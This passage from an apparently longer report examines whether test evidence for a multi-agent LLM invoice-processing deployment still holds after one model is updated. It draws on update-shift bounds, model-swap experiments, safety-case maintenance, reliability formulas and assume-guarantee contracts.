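A lower catch rate can be harmless. A better model will probably fix easy errors first, and many of those will be errors that the checker used to catch. Suppose the new model fixed 80 of the 180 errors that the checker had caught and none of the 20 that it had missed. The checker would catch 100 of the remaining 120, or about 83%, and miss the same 20 as before. The harm in the example comes from 40 additional missed errors, which are either new mistakes that the checker cannot detect or old ones that it no longer flags because the new model's wording is so confident.

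The company's records could hide the problem. The number of errors caught falls from 180 to 60, so a manager who sees only the checker's reports would conclude that errors had fallen by two-thirds. Somebody has to compare a sample of approved invoices with the originals to find the 60 that got through.

The calculation leaves out correct invoices that the checker stops by mistake. If the old model's hesitant wording caused many of these, the new model would save the clerks some work. The company would have to weigh that saving against 40 more wrong payments.

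### How far an update can shift a conversation

Xie and colleagues studied teams of agents that take turns to add messages to a shared conversation. Updating one agent changes the conversations that the others see, and they proved a limit on the size of this shift:

|E′[*f*] − E[*f*]| ≤ (√2 γ / (1 − γ)) × √*D* × ‖*f*‖∞

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *f* is any measurement that gives a number for the conversation at a given turn, for example 1 if it contains a wrong amount that no agent has challenged and 0 if it does not. E[*f*] is the average of *f* with the old team and E′[*f*] its average with the updated team.
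- ‖*f*‖∞ is the largest absolute value that *f* can take, which is 1 in this example.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later turns count. In both averages, turn *t* has the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, counting from *t* = 0. When γ is 0.9, the first ten turns carry about two-thirds of the weight.
- *D* is the divergence between the old team and the updated one, which measures how differently they would continue the same conversation.

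To compute the divergence, let π(*m* | *s*) be the probability that the old team continues conversation *s* with message *m*, and π′(*m* | *s*) the same probability after the update. Then

*D* = the average over *s* of Σ π(*m* | *s*) ln[π(*m* | *s*) / π′(*m* | *s*)]

where the sum runs over all possible messages. The average is over conversations that the old team produces, with the same weights for each turn. If the update changes nothing, *D* is zero.

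In their experiments, Xie and colleagues limited the divergence of each update to 0.01. For the smudged invoice from the earlier example, an update at that limit could raise the share of €1,700 readings from 10% to just under 15%.

With γ = 0.9 and *D* = 0.01, the limit is √2 × 9 × 0.1, or about 1.27. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the bound says nothing about the probability of a failure. For it to guarantee a change of no more than one percentage point, *D* would have to be at most

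(0.01 / (9√2))² ≈ 0.0000006

On the smudged invoice, this would allow the share of €1,700 readings to rise from 10% to about 10.03%. A test with two thousand invoices could not detect a change that small.

The bound is very loose for the invoice company because it has to cover teams whose agents speak many times and react to one another. In the company's chain, the extraction agent writes only one message, at the start, and the other two agents respond to any given message as they did before. The probability of a wrong payment therefore cannot change by more than the distribution of that first message does. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Xie and colleagues use in their proof, limits this change to √(*D*/2). A divergence of 0.01 then allows a change of about 7 percentage points. To guarantee a change of no more than one point, the divergence must be at most 0.0002.

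Even that condition probably can't be met, because the divergence of a message is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. In a record of 200 tokens, each token could contribute only 0.000001 on average. The company also could not check the condition, because it would need both versions' probabilities for every token, and most services don't return them. The bound limits how far the results could move but doesn't predict that they will, and the change could be an improvement.

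The shifts also accumulate when several agents change. Suppose a team has *n* agents, and somebody updates them one after another using conversations recorded before the first update. The second agent then trains on conversations that one update has since altered, the third on conversations that two have altered, and so on. The total number of such mismatches is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

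which grows with the square of *n*. Xie and colleagues avoid this by recording new conversations after every update. In teams of small models, the measured mismatch grew roughly with the square of the team's size when they reused old recordings, and roughly in proportion to its size under their own method. With eight agents, their method reached 87.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 58.7% for training on old recordings. Part of that gain came from the limit they placed on each update. In another test, the new recordings added about 11% to the amount of text the agents had to produce.

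These results are about training, but the invoice company would make the same mistake if it tested a new checker only on what A's old model wrote in March.

### Replacing one model in a team

Xie and colleagues also tested a larger change. They trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 20 rounds, then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The team's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by 18% and recovered gradually as training continued. The paper does not specify whether the 18% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points.

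In another version of the experiment, they first trained the new 8-billion-parameter agent to imitate the old one, which was a fifth of its size, because the other two agents had learned to work with the old one. They trained it on 500 sample conversations until the divergence was within their limit. This removed most of the initial drop, and they report a gain of 27% on AIME24 by the end of training. A third team, which restarted training from scratch after the swap, was still behind when the training budget ran out.

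The models in this experiment were small and had trained together, whereas models from different developers usually have not trained together. The invoice company's agents are probably less closely adapted to one another, so a swap might disturb them less. But the team recovered through further training, and the company cannot retrain A's, B's and C's models together. It can only adjust its prompts and software.

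Andrews and colleagues swapped models that had not been trained together and found that upgrades helped. They used a part of the Gaia2 benchmark in which the main agent receives the user's request but cannot open any apps. Each app has its own agent, which the main agent has to message to get anything done. They tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles. An all-Llama team solved 8.5% of the tasks, and an all-Claude team solved 29.3%. The two mixed teams solved 16.2% and 18.3%, about twice the all-Llama score, though the paper's text and table differ on which mixed team got which score.

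The two upgrades had nearly independent effects. Adding the mixed teams' gains to the starting score of 8.5% gives 26.0%, and the all-Claude team's 29.3% is within the margin of error of that. If models from different developers had worked badly together, the mixed teams would have scored much lower. However, Claude 4 Sonnet was so much stronger than Llama 4 Maverick that a gain was to be expected. An update to a newer version of the same model usually brings a smaller gain, which a mismatch could more easily cancel. The average scores could also hide regressions.

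In the same benchmark, one change helped a model working alone but hurt a team. Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from low to high increased its average score on the six groups of single-agent tasks from 36.2% to 46.1%. When GPT-5 played the main agent and all the app agents, the same change lowered the score from 24.6% to 17.9%. Chance does not readily explain the difference. Andrews and colleagues give no reason for it, but one possibility is that slow agents use up the tasks' time limits while waiting for each other's replies. The team solved only 11.5% of tasks at the minimal setting, so more reasoning was not always harmful. Every agent changed at once in this test, as would happen if a deployer ran all its agents on one model and the developer altered a default.

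Neither Andrews and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured how well one agent caught another's errors, so their experiments don't show how often an update causes a loss like the one in the invoice calculation.

The agents in Gaia2 wrote to one another in ordinary text, which any language model can read. Some researchers save time by passing a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, directly to the next model. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a connection still works when the sender is replaced. The tests used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on mathematics problems and on choosing the next action in a simulated household. Without a message from the sender, the receiver solved almost none of the tasks.

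| Task | Receiver | Original sender | New sender | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen | 12.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics | Llama | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Household actions | Qwen | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Household actions | Llama | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After the swap, the pair kept 1.5% to 10% of the benefit of communicating on the mathematics problems and none on the household tasks. The receiver and the connection had not changed, but they could use little or none of the information in the new sender's numbers.

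Zhu and colleagues then placed a third model between the two and trained separate connections on either side of it, so a new sender requires only one new connection. Across eight combinations of the small models, accuracy averaged 14.8% on mathematics and 27.3% on household actions. They interpret this as restored communication, but it is not clear how much the sender contributed, because the middle model also received a prompt describing the task. A faster variant built the receiver's input from that prompt without using the sender's hidden states. It scored higher, at 18.0% and 36.6%, and its results were identical whichever model was the sender.

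The invoice company could not build such a connection anyway, since developers don't give customers access to their models' hidden states. The experiment does show an advantage of text, which the next agent can still read even if a new model words things differently.

### One model in its surrounding software

A mismatch can also arise between a single model and the software around it. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) tested 57 agents on 11 benchmarks of scientific research, such as finding papers and repeating published experiments. Many of these agents used the same software with different models, so comparing their scores shows the effect of changing the model. With ReAct, a general design in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, replacing OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 raised the average score from 39.4% to 44.0%.

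Three of the four specialised agents that were also run with GPT-5 did worse with it than with the best earlier model. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with ReAct's on the same tasks.

| Specialised agent and its task | Best earlier model | GPT-5 | ReAct with o3 | ReAct with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA: long answers to scientific questions | 87.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 85.9 | 66.4 | 79.8 |
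| DataVoyager: finding hypotheses in data | 31.1 (o3) | 29.6 | 33.7 | 30.5 |
| Asta Code: running experiments from papers | 16.3 (GPT-4.1) | 13.5 | 16.3 | 41.1 |
| Table Synthesis: tables for literature reviews | 41.6 (o3) | 42.6 | 32.9 | 29.4 |

Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have been tuned for workflows like ReAct's and adapts less well to others. The results for Asta Code support this. It matched ReAct with the older models but fell far behind with GPT-5, by too much to be chance. Scholar QA fits the explanation to some extent, although it still beat ReAct with GPT-5. The results on the other two tasks do not fit. DataVoyager and ReAct both did slightly worse with GPT-5, so the new model may have been no better at data analysis. On the table task, the specialised agent improved slightly while ReAct did worse.

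Each specialised agent's decline is also weak evidence on its own. The declines range from 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% intervals overlap in every case. The comparison uses the best of several earlier models, which makes a decline more likely because that model's score may have been partly luck. Bragg and colleagues also ran the experiments over several months and did not pin some of the models, including the GPT-5 in Scholar QA and DataVoyager. Even so, Scholar QA's customers would have had little reason to welcome the change, since the cost per question rose from about $0.13 to $1.10.

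DataVoyager comes closest to a multi-model deployment because it combined the model that changed with GPT-4o, which stayed the same. The other results in the table each involve one model and its surrounding software. ReAct's average improved with GPT-5, but its scores fell on four of the 11 benchmarks. One of these involves reproducing published analyses, and ReAct's score on it fell from 56.8% to 45.9%, though the intervals are wide.

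Asta Code's score fell by less than three points, which would be easy to overlook in a test for regressions. The improvement it missed was larger, since ReAct did three times as well with the same model. A company that has worked for months to fit its prompts and software to an old model may likewise gain nothing from a better one. It could rebuild the agent around the new model, but that would change the configuration again and require more testing.

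## The argument that assurance ends when one model changes

After developer A's June update, the invoice company still has its March results, but the configuration they describe no longer exists. An argument with five premises leads to the conclusion that these results are no longer enough:

1. A test gives evidence about the configuration that the deployer tested.
2. The property the deployer cares about, such as never paying the same bill twice, depends on how the constituents interact.
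3. An update to one constituent makes a different configuration.
4. Old evidence supports a claim about the new configuration only if there is reason to think that the relevant behaviour carried over.
5. The deployer usually has no such reason.

If all five are true, a deployer usually loses its assurance of the whole deployment when any one model changes. The deployment has not necessarily become unsafe. The June configuration may make fewer wrong payments than the March one, but the company cannot yet justify that claim.

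The argument also applies to evidence of faults. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of the rules that programmers give coding agents after something goes wrong. It warns that "nothing signals when a model upgrade has made them obsolete", and recommends recording with each rule the model version that prompted it and a date for retesting. The invoice company may have told A's old model not to confuse delivery dates with due dates. The new model may never make that mistake, and the March list of weaknesses is as out of date as the March accuracy figures.

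### Void, suspended or weakened

People who accept the argument can still disagree about whether an update removes all assurance, removes all of it until someone has assessed the change, or removes only some.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) come closest to the first view in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Their draft proposes a signed profile for each agent a bank deploys, stating how autonomously the agent works, in what setting, with which permitted actions and under which controls. Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early. A model change that "can alter tested behavior" ordinarily voids the profile, as does a new way for agents to delegate work to one another. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and they also want each profile to separate changes that void it from those that need a partial retest and those with no effect.

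Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, hold the second view in a strict form. Under the rule they proposed in July 2026 for banks' agents, a new version of the underlying model immediately suspends the agent that uses it. The bank discards its record of how the agent normally reasons, repeats the agent's tests, builds a new record and reinstates the agent only if it passes. For agents in the top two of three risk tiers, nobody may waive the rule. The tier depends on a score

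*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*

where *I* is the harm a wrong output could do (1 to 10), *A* is the agent's autonomy (1 to 5) and *T* measures its access to tools (at most 20). Tier 1 starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2.

Suppose the invoice company gives both its payment agent and its extraction agent 5 for autonomy. The payment agent gets 9 for impact and 5 for a tool that releases money, for a score of 29, which puts it in Tier 1. The extraction agent only reads documents, so it gets 4 for impact and 0.5 for tools. Its score of 12.2 puts it in Tier 3, where the company checks for new model versions once a week and may waive the retest. The rule would be weakest for the kind of update that tripled the uncaught errors in the invoice calculation. The company could avoid this by making the extraction agent's impact score include the harm that later agents might do by acting on a wrong reading.

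The rule also calls for testing the updated agent without the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj's framework blocks every agent downstream of one that has failed its tests. But if the new extraction agent passes, the checking agent keeps its validated status, even if it can no longer catch the extractor's errors. They criticise older bank rules for ignoring risks that arise between agents that have each passed their own tests, but their rule on model versions does not cover those risks either. They tested their framework on 17 simulated agents with invented data, so there is no evidence yet of how it would work in a bank.

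Suspension can also cause long periods of downtime. If three developers each made four changes a year and each retest took a week, the deployment would be out of service for twelve weeks, nearly a quarter of the year.

Others accept that an update calls for new testing but let the amount vary. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends assessing each change and revalidating in proportion to the risk. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* advises operators to replay recorded faults after every update and to accept the new model only if an automatic validator approves its actions. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey, calls for validation after any change to a car's hardware or software but does not say whether engineers must repeat all the tests or can select some.

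On the third view, old evidence loses some of its force. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much, with equipment such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system in mind. Suppose the old system fails on a known share *p* of occasions, and an assessor is confident to degree *c* that the new system is no worse. With probability *c*, the new failure rate is at most *p*. With probability 1 − *c* it is higher, and nothing rules out that the new system fails every time. The expected failure rate is therefore at most

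*cp* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose the invoice company's old rate of uncaught errors was 1%. If the company is certain that the new configuration is no worse, it can still guarantee a rate of at most 1%. If it is 99% confident, that limit rises to about 2%, and at 95% confidence it rises to about 6%.

A little testing removes most of that doubt, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. Littlewood and colleagues also review a formula for tests without failures. Under this formula, if the company starts with 95% confidence and then finds no error in 20 typical invoices, the limit falls from 6% to about 1.1%. That figure is an average over the company's uncertainty, so it can hide a small chance of a much higher rate. It also depends on the initial 95%, which the company would have to justify.

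### Safety cases and their upkeep

Engineers have long dealt with evidence that goes out of date. In many industries, the owner of a dangerous system has to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an established standard in defining this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The argument connects a general claim to narrower claims, and those to test results and other evidence, so a reader can see which claims depend on which evidence.

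Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from design to decommissioning. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI because it concentrates on the decision to deploy. A case that its owner files away after approval can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that satisfies the rules without making anyone safer. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but the owner of an AI application can't freeze a model that somebody else maintains. Changes such as retraining "invalidate static evidence", so the owner has to keep renewing claims and evidence as the system evolves.

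Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out a procedure for such renewals, intended to maintain a "living argument" that always describes the current system correctly. When something changes, the engineer first traces the effects upwards from the affected evidence through every claim that relies on it, deliberately marking everything the change could affect. The engineer then decides which marked claims really are affected, records a reason for clearing each of the others, and repairs the affected ones with new evidence, a weaker claim or a narrower use.

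One of their examples is a reactor control system that must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then found a flaw in the analysis tool. The test results were still well within the limit, so the argument was weaker but still held. The engineers could have left the argument as it was, but Kelly and McDermid thought it best to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool.

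The invoice company might likewise base its claim that it never pays a bill twice on the March test and a database rule that rejects any invoice number already paid. An engineer who properly traced the effects of an update to A's model would mark both grounds as affected. The update undermines the March test. It also affects the database rule, which looks independent of the model but works only if the model reads the invoice number correctly. If the model reads an 8 as a 3, the database accepts a paid bill as new.

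Kelly and McDermid's procedure starts when someone notices a change. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced a kind of safety case meant to help manage safety throughout a system's operation. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe one way to do this for aircraft. Software monitors the system in use and colours each claim green, orange or red according to the data. Under their strict rule, a claim turns red if any supporting claim is red. Under the permissive rule, it turns red only if no supporting claim is green. The choice between these rules resembles the choice between voiding assurance and weakening it.

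Denney and colleagues also give a formula for updating an estimated risk. If an event occurred *m* times in *N* runs and another *t* times in the next *k*, the new estimate is

(*m* + *t*) / (*N* + *k*)

This formula would mislead the invoice company after a model change. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 March invoices had an uncaught error, and then A's update raises the true rate from 1% to 3%. In the next 500 invoices, the company should expect 15 uncaught errors instead of 5. That excess would be a clear warning, but the new estimate would be only 35/2,500, or 1.4%. The company would have to process 6,000 invoices after the update before the estimate reached 2.5%, because the formula averages results from two configurations as if they came from one.

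*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which concerns robots that work alongside people, notes that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". Preparing a case for every configuration in advance is not a realistic alternative. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) points out that convoys of vehicles and fleets of robots can combine their services in too many ways for that. Even three models with four versions each allow 64 configurations.

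### Random answers and routine patches

The argument may seem to rule out assurance even when no model changes. An unchanged model's answers still vary from run to run, so if evidence covers only what the company tested, the March results were already out of date when the test ended.

This objection to premise 1 rests on a confusion between a single answer and the distribution it comes from. The two thousand invoices were a sample of the March configuration's behaviour, including its randomness, so they support claims about how often it makes errors. Hsu and colleagues recommend repeated runs for the same reason. An update can change the distribution itself, and more runs of the old version would not show by how much. Randomness did limit how precisely the company knew the error rate. With 20 errors in two thousand invoices, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.6%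 to 1.5%, so an update that moved it from 1% to 1.1% would not have contradicted anything the company could justifiably claim.

Premise 3 faces a similar objection, since companies patch all their software and rarely declare their assurance lost. Taken literally, the premise means that any change creates a new configuration, even if the company only lets the payment agent wait eleven minutes for an objection instead of ten. That is true by definition, but the new configuration loses the support of the old evidence only if premises 4 and 5 also hold. They often don't hold for an ordinary patch, because the vendor can list the lines of code it changed and the customer can usually test the patch before installing it. But further training typically alters all of a model's weights, and the company couldn't use a list of changed weights to work out which invoices the model now reads differently.

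### Better parts and the whole

The best objection to premise 2 is that better parts usually make a better whole. In the Gaia2 tests, replacing either model in a two-model team with a stronger one roughly doubled the team's score. So a company that learns A's new model is more accurate has some reason to expect better results overall.

Some properties also depend on one agent alone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes a similar distinction between a car's sensing and its driving decisions. Engineers can check sensing offline by comparing what the car detects with recorded scenes with known contents. Driving decisions are harder to check this way because the right decision depends on how other drivers respond. In the invoice deployment, the extraction agent's accuracy resembles sensing, since the company can measure it by comparing the agent's readings with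 the invoices. The checking agent's catch rate, however, depends on what the extraction agent writes.

The company cares about the rate of wrong payments, which depends on both. As the invoice calculation showed, a more accurate extractor can raise that rate. *VITAL* describes the mechanism, in which later components accept an early error and build on it until the result is coherent but wrong for the situation.

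A better average can also hide a decline in the property that needs assurance. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that answers questions from a research group's own papers and can run on different models. On one set of questions, the software raised a model's accuracy from 38.7% to 87.4%, and the pattern held for three models from two developers, which is good evidence that a benefit can carry over from one model to another. Fischer and colleagues then removed the papers that contained the answers, so the assistant should have declined to answer. On questions it had previously answered correctly, it declined about nine times in ten with the two Qwen models, but only eight times in ten with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Switching from Qwen to gpt-oss-20b would keep most of the benefit but about double the share of answers that the assistant should have withheld.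 The software includes these tests so that users can repeat them after changing any component.

### Small changes and harmless updates

A deployer might reject premise 5 by arguing that a small change should have a small effect. Some evidence supports this. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) describes a way to certify how reliably an agent chooses among a fixed set of tools. When harmless additions increased the set from 300 tools to 1,300, the certified figure fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 in one test and from 0.22 to 0.19 in another. The paper therefore suggests a lightweight check for drift after each change, with full recertification only if the drift exceeds a threshold.

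But a change can be small by one measure and large by another. GPT-4's new capital letters in 2023 would hardly have bothered a reader, but they could have stopped a program from working. Kelly and McDermid count innocuous-looking changes among the main difficulties in maintaining a safety case. The invoice company also can't tell how small an update is, since it sees neither version's weights, whereas the researchers in the tool experiment knew exactly what they had added. Even if the company could measure the update, Xie and colleagues' proven limit on how far an update can shift a conversation is too loose to rule out a serious effect.

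The company could instead appeal to experience, since most updates cause no visible harm. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*. They tested five short programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot before it clicks. They ran the programs on one Claude model and then on a larger one, and tested two such changes on each of two sets of tasks, for four settings in total. On one set, the programs raised the larger models' accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 percentage points, while on the other they made no difference or lowered it by up to 10.4 points. No program detectably switched from helping to hurting, or the reverse, after either change. In three of the four settings, keeping the old decisions about which programs to use was as good as the best possible choice.

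This supports carrying some decisions over to a new model, but Zhang and colleagues limit the claim. All three models came from one developer, every change was to a larger model, and they tested no updates from one snapshot to the next. Since no program switched, their comparisons "cannot test the case recertification is for". The programs' effects also changed in size by as much as 6.9 points in the final test. A change that large could matter to a company that needs to keep errors below 1%, even if the program still helped on average.

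A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten updates in a row have done no harm, the share of updates that are harmful could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even if only one update in twenty is harmful, a deployment that goes through twelve updates a year has a 46% chance of at least one harmful update in a year, assuming the updates are independent. Harm can also go unnoticed because nobody looked for it, as when the checking agent's reports showed errors falling while more wrong invoices went through.

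A company that has compared approved invoices with the originals after many updates has a reason to expect the next update to be harmless, so premise 5 is partly false for that company. It could put a number on its confidence and use the formula from Littlewood and colleagues. However, they warn that starting with the old system's range of likely failure rates and then adding the new test results would give too optimistic an answer, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable.

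### Known faults in the old version

Companies that took the argument seriously might refuse updates in order to protect their evidence, and so keep faults that the developer has already fixed. Suppose A discovers that a hidden line in an invoice can make its March model report a different bank account, and the June version fixes this. If A stayed with the March version, it would have test results for its exact configuration, but criminals could still use the known fault to steal from it.

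The argument concerns what the deployer is justified in believing about a configuration, though, and it doesn't imply that the company should keep the old version. The March evidence would not provide much assurance in this case anyway. Kelly and McDermid point out that experience in use can undermine a safety case even if the system stays the same, and the discovery of the hidden-line attack does that. The company would have to choose between a version with a serious known fault and a version it has not tested. It could reasonably take the update at once and have a clerk release payments until it has tested the new configuration.

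The objection does count against any rule that makes old versions the safe default. A rule like Narayanan and Nagaraj's avoids that problem by stopping the agent instead of keeping it on the old model, but stopping the agent can cause late payments.

### An update in a language the deployment never uses

Suppose developer A changes only how its model answers in Thai, and all the invoice company's suppliers write in English or German. The configuration has changed, so premise 3 applies. But the model's answers to the company's invoices have the same distribution as before, so the March results are as good as before. The view that every model change voids assurance therefore implies that the company lost its assurance for no reason.

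Hsu and colleagues' rule can avoid this result because it covers only changes that can alter tested behaviour, and nobody tested Thai. Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule would still suspend the agent. On the graded view, confidence would fall only to the extent that the company doubted A's description of the update. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) states the principle behind the sensible answer: "An update's consequences follow from the facts it changes." It proposes recording the facts that each piece of evidence depends on, so that an update cancels only the evidence whose facts it alters.

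Finding out which facts an update has altered is difficult. Developers announce what an update is for, but it can do more than they intended, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. If A trained its model further on Thai text, the weights behind its English and German answers probably changed too. A's description would be easier to believe if it had kept the old model unchanged and sent only Thai requests to a new one, although its software might still send the new model a German invoice with a Thai delivery address by mistake.

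The company also has to be right that it never receives Thai invoices. Even if none of the two thousand invoices in its test were Thai, their true share could be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence, and a new supplier could suddenly raise it.

Following Kelly and McDermid's advice to write down the reason for each "no impact" decision, the company could record that A describes the change as limited to Thai, that a sample of old invoices gave the same results as before, and that the decision lapses when the company takes on a supplier who writes in Thai. This would meet premise 4 with a reason others can check, and it would take much less work than repeating the whole March test.

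### A silent update

A deployer can apply any of the three views only once it learns of a change. If A changes its model without disclosing the change, the invoice company will keep citing the March results, even though its assurance may be void. It won't apply a rule that suspends the agent, and it won't lower its confidence.

Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that comparing an agent with a record made under an older model can give "a false sense of coverage". But they detect new versions by regularly querying the provider's API, as often as every hour for the riskiest agents. This works only if the provider reports the change, so it would not have detected the faults at Anthropic in August 2025, when the model's version stayed the same. Their framework also compares the agent's written reasoning with the earlier record, which might detect a large shift. However, some providers hide their models'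 reasoning, and Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

A model change can be disclosed without being detectable by the software that calls the model. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a research system that was using V4 Flash when DeepSeek redirected the name in September 2026. There was a notice, but nothing visible to the calling software changed. The paper concludes that recording the model's name does not establish which model produced a result, and proposes recording, in every round, the identifier of the model actually served. That helps if the provider returns an accurate identifier that is more precise than the name the customer sent.

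The invoice company can hardly be blamed for trusting its March results, since it has had no sign of a change. But it is mistaken, because assurance requires confidence that the evidence justifies, and those results concern a model that is no longer in use.

It does have one general reason for doubt, which is that silent changes happen. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 large suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate applied to the company's three models, and the changes were independent, the probability that none of them had changed after *t* years would be

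e^(−3 × 0.86 × *t*) = e^(−2.58*t*)

After three months this probability is about 52%. The average rate of change comes mostly from hosts of open-weight models. At 0.43 changes a year, the highest rate consistent with OpenAI's record, the probability would be 72%. At either rate, the company should become less confident as time passes, even if it sees no sign of a change.

Hsu and colleagues account for this loss of confidence by giving every profile an expiry date. They also mention a stricter option, in which a profile lapses after a fixed number of days unless somebody confirms it with fresh information. To keep the chance of an unnoticed large change below 10%, the company would have to check its models about every two weeks if large changes occur at the average rate, or once a month at the lower rate.

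## When earlier evidence still counts after a change

The invoice company could keep its March results after the Thai update because it had a reason to think the update did not affect them, but it had to find that reason afterwards. Engineers, model developers and regulators have tried to work out such reasons in advance, so that people know which evidence still counts when a part changes. Most of their methods need something from the party making the change that a deployer of rented models often can't get.

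### A contract for the invoice checker

An assume-guarantee contract states what one part of a system will deliver (the guarantee) if its inputs meet stated conditions (the assumption). *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides from the aircraft electronics company Rockwell Collins, has small numerical examples. One part assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice its input. Another also assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below its input plus 15. If the first part's output feeds into the second and the first part's input stays below 10, then the first part's output stays below 20, which meets the second part's assumption, and the final output stays below 35.

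The engineer can now replace the first part with any other that meets the same contract. The new part needs testing against that contract, but the conclusion about the whole still follows. If the replacement guarantees only an output below three times its input, the second part might receive a 25, which its contract doesn't cover.

Researchers have adapted these contracts to language model agents. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a contract lists the documents an agent needs before it starts and those it must hand over, such as a review log from a reviewing agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds limits on resources and thresholds for quality, and a violation automatically ends the agent's run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls. In one example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation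 information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. A contract can also cover the order of events, with rules such as

G(trigger → F response)

where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "then or later". If the trigger is a refund request, the agent must respond to every request before the run ends.

A contract for the invoice company's checking agent might look like this:

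| | Clause | Can a program check it on every invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The record has an invoice number, supplier, bank account, amount and due date in a fixed format, with the scan attached | Yes |
| Assumes | No agent has altered the supplier database | Yes, from the database's log |
| Assumes | The extraction agent marks its reading as doubtful when the scan is hard to read | No |
| Promises | It answers "approve", "hold" or "refer" within ten minutes | Yes |
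| Promises | It approves no amount above the one on the purchase order | Yes |
| Promises | It never writes to the supplier database | Yes, through permissions |
| Promises | It stops at least 90% of records with a wrong amount or account | No |
| Promises | It refers an invoice to a clerk whenever a careful person would | No |

The company's own software can enforce the promises about format, limits and permissions, so evidence for them still counts after developer B's model changes. If any version of the checker approves €1,300 against an order for €1,200, the software blocks the payment. But like the database rule against double payments, the software's check can fail if A's model misreads the invoice.

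A program can't check sound judgement or suitable caution in this way. It would need the right answer for each invoice, and if the company had those answers, it would not need the agent. The company can measure the checker's catch rate on old invoices whose correct outcomes it knows, but that rate holds only under the conditions of the test. In the earlier calculation, A's new model sounded surer of its readings, and the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%. This could have happened with every record in the right format and every answer on time. The broken clause was the assumption about doubtful readings, and only a person comparing records with scans would have noticed the break.

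The company could rescue more of its March evidence by sorting errors into types. If the extractor makes *n*ₖ errors of type *k* and the checker catches a share *c*ₖ of them, then

uncaught errors = Σ *n*ₖ(1 − *c*ₖ)

Suppose that in March A's old model marked 160 of its 200 errors as doubtful, and the checker caught all of these but only 20 of the 40 unmarked ones. In June the company runs A's new model alone on the same invoices and finds 120 errors, none of them marked. Using the March catch rate for unmarked errors, the company can predict that 60 will get through, without testing the checker again. Because that rate is based on only 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, which would let through between 41 and 79 errors. Even 41 is about twice the 20 that got through in March, so the company would know that it should not accept the update as it stands.

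This works only if the new model's unmarked errors are about as easy to spot as the old model's. If the new model invents a plausible bank account number where the old one left out a digit, the March catch rate is of little use. The company could check the 120 errors for new kinds before relying on the prediction.

### What aviation assumes about access

Aviation engineers worked on the same problem much earlier. In *Modular Certification*, John Rushby (2001), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, noted that authorities certify an aeroplane as a whole, with no established way to certify a piece of software separately and reuse the result in another aircraft. He proposed assume-guarantee reasoning as a basis for doing so. One example in his slides is an engine controller that sends thrust data to the thrust reverser's software, which runs on the same computer. Engineers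 would certify each program on assumptions about the other, and then aim to conclude that the combination is safe.

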